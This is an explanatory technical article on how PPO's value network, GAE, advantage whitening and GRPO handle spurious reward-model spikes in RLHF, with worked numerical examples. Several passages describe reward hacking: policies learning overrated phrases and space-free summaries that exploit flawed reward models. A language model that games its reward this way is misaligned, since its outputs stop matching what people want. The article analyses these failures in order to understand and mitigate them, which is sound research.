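# The value network in RLHF with PPO, and whether it amplifies or damps spurious reward spikes

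## PPO for language models, the value network and spurious reward spikes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any response with a single number, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the last step, a general algorithm from research on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used PPO to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the model that made RLHF widely known.

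PPO needs an extra network, the value network or critic, which predicts how much reward a response will still collect. The language model learns from the difference between the reward and this prediction, so the critic affects how much each reward changes the model. Rewards are sometimes wrong, and occasionally they may be far too high. Researchers disagree about whether the critic reduces the effect of such errors, leaves it unchanged or amplifies it.

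### The four networks

The policy is the language model being trained. It usually starts as a model that already imitates human-written answers. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of that starting model, called the reference, in memory to measure how far the policy has moved from it.

The reward model reads a prompt with a complete response and outputs one number. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, then fitted the reward model to the resulting pairs by minimizing

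−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the response that the labeler preferred, y₂ the other response, and σ the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores after training so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also sets no upper limit on a score.

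PPO adds a network called the critic to simpler methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the critic as another copy of the language model. A layer called the value head turns the model's last hidden state at each token into one number, the predicted reward still to come. The critic's starting weights come from the reward model or the policy.

### One training iteration

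NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the guide to an open training library, describes an order of operations. Adapted to a learned reward model, the order is as follows.

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The critic predicts, at every token of every response, the reward still to come.
4. The policy and the reference compute the probability of each token, which the trainer needs for a penalty on drifting away from the reference.
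5. The trainer combines rewards and predictions into advantages: estimates of how much better each token turned out than the critic expected.
6. The trainer updates the critic towards the returns it has just observed, and then updates the policy, raising the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowering it for the rest.

The last step repeats on the same batch before the policy generates new responses. NVIDIA's example configuration makes four passes over each batch. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used openly available models to rebuild OpenAI's early experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, and also made four passes. Their runs used a million responses in batches of 512, or just under 2,000 iterations.

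The trainer computes the advantages once per batch, before updating either network. Although it then updates the critic before the policy, what the critic learns from a surprising score comes too late to change the advantages for that batch. Critic lag, the delay between a change in the policy's rewards and the corresponding change in the critic's predictions, is therefore at least one iteration and can be much longer.

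### Rewards and returns at the level of tokens

PPO was made for agents that act step by step, so the trainer has to treat a response as a series of steps. The state sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action aₜ is the next token. The reward model supplies only one score R for the whole response, and the trainer attaches it to the last token. Every token also carries a penalty for departing from the reference:

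rₜ = −β [ log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ], with R added at the last token

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the token and π_ref is the probability that the reference gives to it. The average of the bracketed term over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty (0.05 for Huang and colleagues). Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimizing the reward model, which means raising the score in ways that no longer match what people want. In one summary from Huang and colleagues' logs, the last token has a score of 4.50 and all the other rewards are penalties of this kind, so only the last token's reward reflects the summary's quality.

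The return is the sum of rewards from a token onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Language model training normally sets it to 1, so the return is a plain sum of rewards. The value of a state is the average return over all the ways the policy might continue from there, V(sₜ) = E[Gₜ | sₜ], and the critic estimates this average from the unfinished text.

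### From predictions to advantages

The building block of the advantage is the critic's one-step error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The temporal-difference error, δ, is the reward for a token plus the critic's prediction after it, minus the critic's prediction before it. If the prediction rises from 1.0 to 1.4 over a token with a penalty of 0.1, δ is 0.3, and the token looks like a good choice. At the last token there is no later prediction, so δ is the final reward minus the critic's last prediction. The reward model's score enters the calculation only at this token.

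Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds the errors up, giving less weight to those further ahead:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the rest of the response counts towards a token's advantage. At λ = 0, the advantage is just the token's own error, which relies on the critic's next prediction instead of the rewards that actually arrive later. This is called bootstrapping. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving Âₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ), the observed return minus the prediction. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for λ, and both NVIDIA's example and Huang and colleagues use it.

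At λ = 1, PPO subtracts a prediction that depends only on the text before the token. This doesn't change the expected direction of the policy's update, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one and the effects of subtracting a constant cancel on average. A poor critic therefore makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them. Below 1, the critic's later predictions also enter the advantage, and systematic errors in them bias the update. Schulman and colleagues considered bias the more serious problem because more samples average out noise but don't reduce bias.

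Many implementations, including that of Huang and colleagues, then whiten the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Whitening makes each response's advantage depend on the rest of the batch, so a single bad score can change the advantages of unrelated responses.

### The two updates

For the policy, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed to maximize the average over tokens of

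min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ )

where ρₜ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy generated it, and the clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a 10% chance at sampling time. If its advantage is positive, the objective goes flat once the chance passes 12%, and further passes over the batch have no reason to raise it more. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any limit on the updates.

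PPO's clip limits the probability ratio but not the advantage, so it offers less protection against inflated advantages than it may seem to. On the first gradient step after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1, so an inflated advantage enters that step at full size. If a trainer takes only one step per batch, which Lambert notes is common for language models, the clip never takes effect.

The critic's update minimizes a squared error:

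( V(sₜ) − Vₜ^target )²

The critic's target is the advantage plus its old prediction. This sum equals the observed return when λ = 1. The squared-error loss pulls the critic's predictions towards the average return and makes the critic respond most strongly to its largest errors.

To check whether the critic has learned anything, practitioners monitor explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

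Explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts. A value near 1 means the critic is accurate, 0 means it does no better than guessing the same constant for every state, and a negative value means it does worse. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simple model of the critic's errors, that subtracting the critic's prediction gives less noisy advantages than subtracting the batch average when explained variance is positive, and noisier ones when it is negative. Explained variance ignores constant offsets, so a critic that predicts three points too high everywhere gets the same value as one that is exactly right. It is also sensitive to outliers. One enormous return that the critic failed to predict raises the variance of the returns and the variance of the critic's errors by about the same amount, which pushes explained variance towards zero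 even if the critic predicts every other response well.

### GRPO, the comparison without a critic

DeepSeekMath introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's ratio clipping but trains no critic. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and the trainer computes the advantage of response i as Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation), where rᵢ is the response's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO shows how a reward spike affects the advantages when a group average replaces a critic's learned predictions.

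### Spurious reward spikes

A spurious reward spike is a rare, very high reward-model score that the response does not deserve. What counts as very high depends on the model. For the smallest reward models of Huang and colleagues, with about a billion parameters, validation scores had a mean of 2.1, a standard deviation of 1.7 and a maximum of 8.3. A muddled summary that deserves a 2 but gets an 8 would be a spike on that scale.

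Some spikes are one-off scoring errors, in which the reward model gives one text a strange score but scores similar texts normally. A reward model is normally deterministic, so the identical text would get the same score again, but a policy that samples its tokens at random will seldom write the same fifty tokens twice. Clean published examples are scarce, probably because a single odd score is rarely enough for a paper. The nearest case in Huang and colleagues' work concerns summaries that hit the length limit before the policy produces an end-of-text token. Their reward model had learned to give meaningful scores only at that token. It still outputs a number for a truncated summary, but training never constrained that number, so Huang and colleagues call the reward undefined and substitute a fixed −1. In their models the outputs at other tokens were almost always negative, so the error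 would usually have been an undeserved low score, though an undeserved high one could arise in the same way.

Other spikes come from a repeatable flaw, a feature of the text that reliably raises the score and that the policy can learn to produce. Two of Huang and colleagues' billion-parameter policies learned to write summaries without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". These runs earned a higher total reward than the other billion-parameter runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. This plausibly begins with a few accidental samples that score unusually well. PPO makes their tokens more likely, so more samples show the feature and the unusually high score becomes normal.

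The line between one-off errors and repeatable flaws is not sharp. If cut-off summaries had happened to score well, a policy could easily have learned never to stop. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. A larger batch or a steadier baseline dilutes one-off errors, which are noise, but averaging does not help with a repeatable flaw because the error is in the same direction every time.

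How much a few spikes matter depends on the tails of the reward distribution. Under a normal distribution, a value at least five standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 3.5 million draws, and no single sample affects the average much. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more frequent, and a handful of them can dominate the average. For example, one billionaire in a room changes the average wealth far more than the tallest person changes the average height. If 511 responses in a batch of 512 score 2 each and the other scores 1,000, that one response adds nearly as much to the total as the rest combined (1,022).

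Heavy-tailed errors in the reward would also weaken the usual safeguard, the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with such errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model they started from. Roughly, a policy can shift a little probability onto the few responses with enormous mistaken scores, which raises the average reward substantially but adds only a tiny penalty. The reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed. Spikes can still occur with light tails, though, and the undeserved 8 above would fit comfortably within a light-tailed distribution.

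### What it means to damp or amplify a spike

Suppose again that a response deserves a 2 and gets an 8. "Damping" might refer to the effect on the response's own advantages, which could rise by the full six points, by less, or by more. It might refer to the effect on other responses' advantages, which the spike can change through whitening in the same batch, or later through a critic that has learned to overestimate rewards. Or it might refer to the long-run effect on the policy, measured by whether it shows the flaw more often after hundreds of iterations than it would have with a different critic or with none.

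A critic can damp spikes in one of these senses and amplify them in another. Suppose a critic has fully learned to predict the inflated scores of a repeatable flaw. Flawed responses then get advantages close to zero, which looks like damping. But by then the policy produces the flaw regularly, and a sound response that gets the score it deserves may fall below the critic's prediction, so PPO pushes the policy away from it. The first two senses matter most for one-off errors, since these give the policy no stable feature to drift towards. For repeatable flaws, the third sense matters most, and it is also the hardest to measure.

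Researchers disagree about what the critic does. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) argue in *VRPO* that a strong critic absorbs unstable reward signals and produces more reliable advantages than the rewards alone would support. Pan and colleagues argue that when the only reward comes at the end, a critic can add more noise than it removes. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) argues that rewards should be bounded with a sigmoid, which keeps every score below one, before any critic has to predict them.

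Zhu and colleagues provide the more relevant evidence on spikes because they trained partly against a learned reward model for dialogue, which is close to the case considered here. Pan and colleagues worked with puzzles, web shopping and mathematics, and their theory assumes an automatic checker that decides whether the task succeeded. Such a checker can pass a wrong answer, but the error in the reward is then no larger than the reward for a right answer. A critic may behave quite differently when a single score is off by many standard deviations.

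## What one spurious score does to the advantages

This example uses a batch of 512 responses, each 200 tokens long. Every response deserves a score of 1. The reward model gives 511 of them that score, but it gives the other one 20 because that response contains a phrase it badly overrates. The critic predicts 1 at every token of every response. To keep the arithmetic short, the example has no KL penalty, sets γ to 1, and at first leaves the advantages unwhitened.

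The batch size and the λ of 0.95 used below match the runs of Huang and colleagues. The other numbers are hypothetical, and the results are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a training run. A score of 20 is fairly high, because the top validation scores of Huang and colleagues' reward models averaged between 6 and 12, depending on model size.

### A critic that predicts 1 everywhere

At the first 199 tokens of the spiked response, the critic's one-step error δ is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. At the last token it is 20 − 1 = 19. In the other 511 responses the error is zero at every token, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns only from the spike.

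At λ = 1, every token of the spiked response gets an advantage of 19, including the opening words, which may have nothing to do with the phrase.

At λ = 0.95, the advantage shrinks by 5% with each step back from the end:

Âₜ = 0.95^(200 − t) × 19

The last token still gets an advantage of 19, but a token 50 steps earlier gets about 1.5 and the first token about 0.0007. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) writes GAE in a form that shows why. The advantage is a weighted average of estimates, each of which adds up the actual rewards for some number of tokens and then uses the critic's prediction for the rest. Only the estimate that runs to the end of the response includes the score of 20, and for the first token its weight is 0.95^199, or about 0.00004. The other estimates are all zero because the critic's prediction never changes.

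Summed over the 200 tokens, the advantages come to 3,800 at λ = 1 and 380 at λ = 0.95. Lowering λ damps the spike tenfold, at least in the response's own advantages, but it would also damp a score of 20 that the response deserved. It also leaves the last few tokens with nearly the full advantage of 19, so if the response ends with an ordinary sign-off, PPO mostly reinforces the sign-off.

### A critic that has learned the phrase

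Now suppose the phrase appeared in earlier batches and the critic has learned that high scores follow it. The critic predicts 1 until the phrase ends at token 120, and 15 from then on. The error is now 15 − 1 = 14 at token 120, 20 − 15 = 5 at token 200, and zero at every other token.

| Token | Flat critic, λ = 1 | Flat critic, λ = 0.95 | Critic that jumps to 15, λ = 1 | Critic that jumps to 15, λ = 0.95 |
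|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.0007 | 19 | 0.03 |
| 70 | 19 | 0.02 | 19 | 1.1 |
| 120 (end of the phrase) | 19 | 0.31 | 19 | 14.1 |
| 121 | 19 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 150 | 19 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 19 | 19 | 5 | 5 |

At λ = 1, tokens up to the end of the phrase keep their advantage of 19, and later tokens drop to 5. This lowers the total from 3,800 to 2,680, but the whole reduction comes from tokens that came after the flaw and did not cause it.

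At λ = 0.95, the better critic hardly changes the total advantage of 380, but it shifts credit toward token 120. The advantage there rises about 45-fold, from 0.31 to 14.1, while the advantage at the last token falls from 19 to 5. This shift would be what a critic is for if the phrase deserved its score, but it doesn't, so the better critic makes PPO reinforce the flaw more precisely and unrelated words less.

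Real critics may seldom jump like this. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems and compared the critic's predictions with a more direct estimate of value, which they got by having the policy complete an unfinished response several times and averaging the final rewards. The direct estimates often changed sharply from one point in a solution to the next, while the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. *TPPO* (2026) also finds that standard PPO critics fail to track such changes.

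Li, Yan and colleagues trace part of this flattening to the critic's loss. With a single reward R at the end and λ = 1, the target is R at every token, and the squared error over a response of T tokens splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

Here vₜ is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction over the response. The last term grows when predictions vary within a response, so for any one response the loss pushes the critic toward the same prediction at every token. Over enough varied responses, the loss is still lowest when the critic predicts the true values, so the flattening is a training difficulty, not a permanent limit. When Li, Yan and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated tokens per response, its error fell by 11% to 36%, depending on the point in the response.

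With a flat critic and λ = 0.95, the credit for a spurious phrase stays near the end of the response, where it does little to reinforce the phrase. A sharper critic would move the credit back to the phrase. However, these experiments used rewards of 0 or 1, so no step in a solution could change the value by more than 1. A blatant phrase that reliably adds 19 points gives the critic a much stronger signal, and the critic may learn to raise its value estimate sharply at the phrase even if its estimates stay flat elsewhere.

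### Why no baseline removes the average push

At λ = 1, the critic's prediction serves as a baseline. It depends on the text so far but not on the next token, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged.

Let s be the text so far, a the next token, and b(s) any baseline. The policy gradient multiplies each token's advantage by ∇ log π(a | s), the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The baseline's average contribution is therefore b(s) times

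Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

In the first step, π cancels because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The last steps use the fact that the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1. The expected policy gradient is therefore the same whether the critic predicts 1, 15 or 1,000. In PPO, this holds for the first gradient step after sampling, but ratio clipping can disturb the cancellation on later passes.

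It helps to reduce the example to one choice. Just before the phrase, let the policy write either the phrase, with probability p and a score of 20, or something sound, with a score of 1. An update changes the log-odds of the phrase, log(p / (1 − p)). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for the phrase and −p for the sound text, so the average update is

p (1 − p)(20 − b) − (1 − p) p (1 − b) = 19 p (1 − p)

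and b has dropped out. If the phrase turns up once in 512 responses, the average push towards it is about 0.037 per response, whatever the critic predicts.

The baseline changes which responses move the policy. With b = 1, a response containing the phrase gets an advantage of 19 and sound responses get zero, so the policy moves in large, rare steps, and more than a third of all batches of 512 contain no flawed response. With b = 20, the flawed response gets an advantage of zero, but every sound response gets −19 and raises the log-odds of the phrase by 19/512, or 0.037. The average update is the same as with b = 1 and has almost no noise, so a critic that cancelled the flawed response's advantage in this way would push the policy towards the flaw just as strongly, and more steadily.

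Comparisons of training methods can hide this. Wei and colleagues judge a gradient estimate partly by how closely its direction matches the true gradient of the expected reward. This measure makes sense for tasks with a reliable checker. But when the reward model is flawed, the true gradient points partly towards exploiting the flaw, and a more accurate estimate matches that direction more closely.

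The proof needs a baseline that the score has not influenced. Schulman and colleagues point out that if the trainer updated the critic before computing the advantages, and the critic then fitted the batch perfectly, the advantages would all be zero and the policy would learn nothing. *T1* (2026), which trains a model to carry out long tasks at a computer terminal, does update the critic first, but it trains the policy using the predictions the critic made before that update.

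Below λ = 1 the proof fails, because the critic's later predictions depend on which token the policy chose. With the flat critic at λ = 0.95, the phrase gets an advantage of 0.31 instead of 19, a bias that happens to protect the policy from the spurious score. Most of that protection is lost once the critic learns to predict a sharply higher value at the phrase.

### The batches after a one-off spike

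After the batch with the spike, the trainer moves the critic's predictions on all 200 prefixes of that response towards 20. Many of these prefixes resemble ordinary text. Li, Yan and colleagues found that neighboring tokens in a response produce similar gradients in the critic, so updates from the 200 prefixes are likely to add up instead of canceling. They measured this within single responses, so spillover to other responses is an inference, though a natural one because the critic uses the same weights for every response. The size of the spillover depends on details such as value-loss clipping and limits on outlier gradients.

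Suppose the value network's predictions on ordinary prefixes rise by 0.5, to 1.5. In the next batch, all 512 responses are sound and score 1, so at λ = 1 each of their tokens gets an advantage of −0.5. The absolute values of these advantages add up to 51,200, over thirteen times the total for the response that got the spurious score.

The proof above applies here too, even though this looks like severe amplification. A critic that is 0.5 too high acts as a different baseline, so the error has zero average effect on the policy gradient. It does add noise, because PPO lowers the probability of whatever tokens the policy happened to sample. Whitening subtracts the batch mean, which removes the error completely if it is the same everywhere.

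An uneven error in the critic's predictions does more harm at λ = 0.95 than at λ = 1. Suppose the spiked response also contained an ordinary word, and the critic now predicts 1.5 instead of 1 once that word has appeared. If a sound response uses the word at token 60 and correctly scores 1, the TD error is +0.5 at the word and −0.5 at the last token. At λ = 1 the two cancel, and the word correctly gets an advantage of zero. At λ = 0.95 the −0.5 is discounted almost to zero at token 60, so the word gets an advantage of 0.4996. PPO then reinforces the word even though it did nothing to raise the score. This is a bias, so it recurs in every response that contains the word until the critic unlearns the error.

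If each new batch removes a fifth of the remaining error, the critic needs eleven batches to bring the 0.5 below 0.05. Further spikes during that time would add to the error. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* argues that very large rewards increase the variance of the returns the critic has to fit, so the spikes would also make the critic less accurate in general.

### A repeatable flaw and a critic that lags

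With a repeatable flaw, the critic's estimate can be too low instead of too high. After the phrase has occurred, the critic's input includes it. If the estimate there starts at 1 and closes a fifth of the gap to 20 with each batch, tokens that merely follow the phrase get advantages of 19, 15.2, 12.2, 9.7 and so on at λ = 1. Over all batches these sum to 19 / 0.2 = 95, as much as five batches at the full 19. If the critic closes only a twentieth of the gap each time, the sum is 380, or twenty batches' worth.

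The phrase itself is different, because before it appears the critic can only predict an average. If a share q of responses will contain the phrase, the correct prediction is 1 + 19q. The table shows how the advantages at λ = 1 change as the phrase spreads, at the point where the policy writes either the phrase or something sound. The lagging critic starts at 1 and, in each later row, predicts what was correct one row earlier.

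| Share with the phrase | Up-to-date critic: phrase | Up-to-date critic: sound text | Lagging critic: phrase | Lagging critic: sound text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.05 | −0.95 | 19 | 0 |
| 20% | 15.2 | −3.8 | 18.05 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 9.5 | −9.5 | 15.2 | −3.8 |
| 80% | 3.8 | −15.2 | 9.5 | −9.5 |

The lagging critic keeps the flaw's advantages large for longer, but training still favors the phrase after the critic catches up. The gap in advantage between the phrase and the sound text is 19 in every row for both critics. With an up-to-date critic, more of that gap comes from penalizing sound responses.

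Lag can still affect what the policy learns, because a real training run takes a limited number of noisy steps, not the average step. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this on bandits, toy problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions and receives a reward immediately. With three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared a low baseline with a high one, chosen so that the updates were equally noisy. All fifteen runs with the high baseline ended on the best action, but some with the low baseline settled on the second best. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took, which Chung and colleagues call committal behavior. On a similar problem, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that using the true value as a baseline helps mainly by making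 updates less aggressive, and that reduced variance cannot explain the benefit.

A lagging critic sets the baseline too low, so it should make the policy commit to a rewarded flaw more abruptly. Here the flaw is also the highest-reward option, so a higher baseline would not steer the policy away from it and would at most give the trainer more time to notice. Both papers analyze natural policy gradient, which rescales each update and gives rare actions especially large steps, and neither tests language models. The size of the effect in RLHF is unknown.

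The usual remedy for lag is to train the critic faster. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that proofs that methods of this kind converge require the critic to learn faster than the policy, so that the critic is always nearly up to date with it. *S3AC* (2026) applies this to language models, with a critic learning rate five times the policy's and two passes over each batch for the critic against one for the policy. Wei and colleagues used a critic learning rate 2.5 times the policy's on mathematics. Huang and colleagues, whose setup is closer to ordinary RLHF, list a single learning rate for the whole PPO stage.

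Fast adaptation is a disadvantage when errors are rare and large. A critic that adapts within a few batches to a real change in rewards will also move further after a one-off spike, and it cannot distinguish the two from a single batch.

### A group of eight without a critic

GRPO has no critic and uses the group's average score as the baseline. If the spiked response is in a group of eight and its seven siblings each score 1, the average is 27/8 = 3.375. The spiked response gets an advantage of 20 − 3.375 = 16.625, and each sibling gets −2.375. These figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as does Dr. GRPO, a variant that Wei and colleagues also test.

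GRPO lowers the siblings' advantages in the same batch, whereas with a critic and no whitening they would have been zero. The other 504 responses in the batch are unaffected, though, and the next batch starts with fresh averages, while a contaminated critic carries the error forward. GRPO also applies the 16.625 equally to all 200 tokens, like PPO with a flat critic at λ = 1, so it cannot single out the phrase.

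As with PPO, the penalty on the siblings adds noise but not bias. Comparing each response with the average of the other seven gives an advantage of 19 for the spike and about −2.71 for each sibling. Each baseline doesn't depend on its response's own tokens, so the proof covers it. Using the ordinary group average instead gives seven eighths of these values, which shrinks the average update without changing its direction.

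Noise of this kind can still reverse the update for a good response. Suppose one sibling is better than the rest and scores 3. The spike raises the average from 1.25 to 3.625, which changes that sibling's advantage from +1.75 to −0.625, so the trainer makes that response less likely.

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) measured how often such reversals happen on mathematics problems. It sampled 128 responses to each prompt and used their average to decide which sign each advantage should have, then checked the signs in small groups drawn from the same responses. Reversals were most common in groups of two and four. Deliberately flipping the signs of even 5% of advantages during training lowered accuracy by about 4%. Most of the naturally occurring reversals come from ordinary sampling variation in small groups rather than from a wildly wrong score, so the experiment measures the harm of a reversed sign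 better than the frequency of spikes.

Learned reward models make the problem worse. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) observe that these models' scores are unbounded and vary widely within a group, which makes the group average unstable. When they replaced the scores with ranks in a writing task, they got better results in most domains with two reward models. In a group of eight, ranking reduces the spike's lead over the next-best response from 19 points to one place.

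### Whitening and the size of the outlier

Suppose the trainer whitens N advantages that are equal except for one, which is larger by Δ. Their mean lies Δ/N above the common value, and their standard deviation is Δ√(N − 1)/N. After whitening, the outlier becomes

(Δ − Δ/N) / (Δ√(N − 1)/N) = √(N − 1)

and Δ cancels. For N = 512 the result is about 22.6, and each of the others gets −0.04. The same holds when the trainer whitens over tokens, as long as all responses are equally long and λ is 1. The formula in Huang and colleagues' code gives this value exactly, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

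Whitening raises the spike's advantage from 19 to 22.6. The whitened advantage would also be 22.6 if the reward model had scored the response at 1.2 instead of 20, which gives an advantage of 0.2 before whitening, or at 2,000, which gives 1,999. At λ = 0.95 the effect on single tokens is stronger. Only a few tokens near the end have sizable advantages, so the standard deviation over the batch's 102,400 tokens is just 0.19, and the last token of the spiked response has an advantage of about 100 after whitening.

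These extremes depend on the other responses being identical. If ordinary advantages have a standard deviation of 1.7, about the spread of scores from Huang and colleagues' smallest reward models, whitening at λ = 1 reduces the spike of 19 to about 10, and ordinary advantages are only about a tenth smaller than they would be without the spike. With a score of 200, the whitened spike is 22, and the differences among ordinary responses shrink by about four fifths, so the policy learns very little from that batch about which ordinary responses are better.

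Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for GRPO in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. As one reward in a group of G grows without limit, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) and all the others approach −1/√(G − 1), so the differences among the others vanish. In a group of eight, the limits are 2.65 and −0.38. The largest advantage a spike can produce is therefore smaller in GRPO than in a whitened PPO batch of 512, only because the group is smaller.

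Using an average that resists outliers solves only part of the problem. Kim replaces the group mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. The other responses in the group then correctly get advantages of about zero, but the spike no longer inflates the divisor. If ordinary scores typically lie 0.5 from the median, the spiked response gets an advantage of 19 / 0.5 = 38, far more than under GRPO. Kim's mathematics tasks would not have exposed this, since their rewards don't include scores far outside the normal range.

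Li, Tian and colleagues show that the trade-off is general. If the baseline ignores the outlier and all responses share one divisor, either the outlier's advantage grows without limit or the differences among the other responses disappear. Avoiding both requires limiting the outlier's distance from the baseline before dividing. They do this with a curve that is nearly straight for moderate distances and levels off for large ones. When they deliberately corrupted rewards in tests, training with this curve held up better than a standard group-based method.

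## The view that a good value network absorbs reward noise

A spike strongly affects group averages and batch whitening because they use only a few responses or a single batch. A critic retains what it learned from all earlier batches, so it is a natural place to deal with bad rewards. Its squared-error loss pulls each prediction toward the average return of similar prefixes. If the critic has trained on 10,000 similar prefixes and one of them scores 20 instead of 1, that average rises by 0.0019, whereas the same score raises the average of a group of eight by about 2.4.

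The policy can then learn from the critic's average instead of the individual score. At λ = 0.95, the score's weight in the advantage is below 5% for tokens at least 59 places before the end. In a 200-token response, the policy therefore learns about the first 140 tokens almost entirely from the critic's predictions, which the critic learned from other responses. At λ = 1 this protection disappears, because the prediction is only a baseline.

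A trainer could instead repair the reward model or discard suspicious responses, but both require knowing which scores are wrong. Zhu, Dou and colleagues argue that this is often impossible because the rewards are ambiguous or unreliable from the start. They prefer to work on the critic, which makes a prediction at every token, whereas the reward model gives one score per response.

Even when the trainer can identify bad samples, it may help to keep them in the critic's training data. *EasyPPO* (2026) studies responses that hit a length limit, whose rewards are a source of noise. Dropping these responses from the updates of both networks raised the reward among completed responses, but almost all responses ended up truncated because the policy's updates no longer discouraged running over the limit. *EasyPPO* therefore drops them only from the policy's updates, so the critic still learns the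 true average return, including the risk of truncation. However, a truncated response's low reward reflects a real outcome, while a spurious reward of 20 is an error, and a critic trained on it learns a little of that error.

### VRPO: a critic with a bottleneck

VRPO changes the critic so that it ignores more of the noise. An ordinary critic predicts the return from the model's last hidden state, which encodes many features that have nothing to do with the return. VRPO first compresses this information into a random vector:

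z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution

Here x is the text so far, and the network learns both the mean μ and the spread σ. A small second network predicts the return from z. The loss is

(prediction − return)² + c · KL( p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

The KL term is zero when z follows a standard normal distribution for every text, in which case z carries no information about the text. The coefficient c sets the weight of the KL term, so encoding a feature lowers the critic's total loss only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the weighted KL term.

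This should help with one-off errors, because a feature that coincided with a high score once does not help to predict other returns. But a feature that is overrated every time does help. If a feature occurs in a share p of responses and changes the return by Δ, using it lowers the average squared error by p(1 − p)Δ². The reduction is 0.70 for a phrase that occurs once in 512 responses and adds 19 undeserved points, and 0.25 for a real quality that half the responses have and that adds one point. The phrase also takes fewer bits to encode, about 0.02 against 1, because it is nearly always absent. By this calculation, a tight bottleneck would discard the real quality before the overrated phrase.

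VRPO also adds two losses that keep the critic's hidden states useful for modeling language. A frozen output layer from a language model turns each hidden state into a probability distribution over tokens. One loss is the entropy of this distribution, which is low when the distribution concentrates on a few tokens. The other is the negative log-probability of the actual token, on which perplexity is based. Both losses have a weight of 0.5 and apply to the roughly 80% of tokens where the distribution is most uncertain or gives the actual token the lowest probability. Zhu, Dou and colleagues expect these losses to keep the critic focused on meaningful words when the returns are noisy.

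The evidence for this mechanism is modest. Zhu, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out keywords in each response and compared them with the 20 tokens with the highest advantages. These tokens covered 26.8% of the keywords with VRPO and 24.0% with PPO. Neither of VRPO's two components beat plain PPO on its own, though each should have if it filtered noise by itself. Averaged over four math benchmarks, the bottleneck alone reached 38.5% and the language losses alone 39.3%, compared with 39.5% for PPO and 40.3% for GRPO. Only the combination did clearly better, at 42.4%.

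### VRPO under noisy rewards

For math and science questions, Zhu, Dou and colleagues created noisy rewards by majority vote. A model answered each training question five times, and its most common answer became the label if enough answers agreed. A wrong label affects the reward for every response to that question, so these errors can be systematic, though they are bounded.

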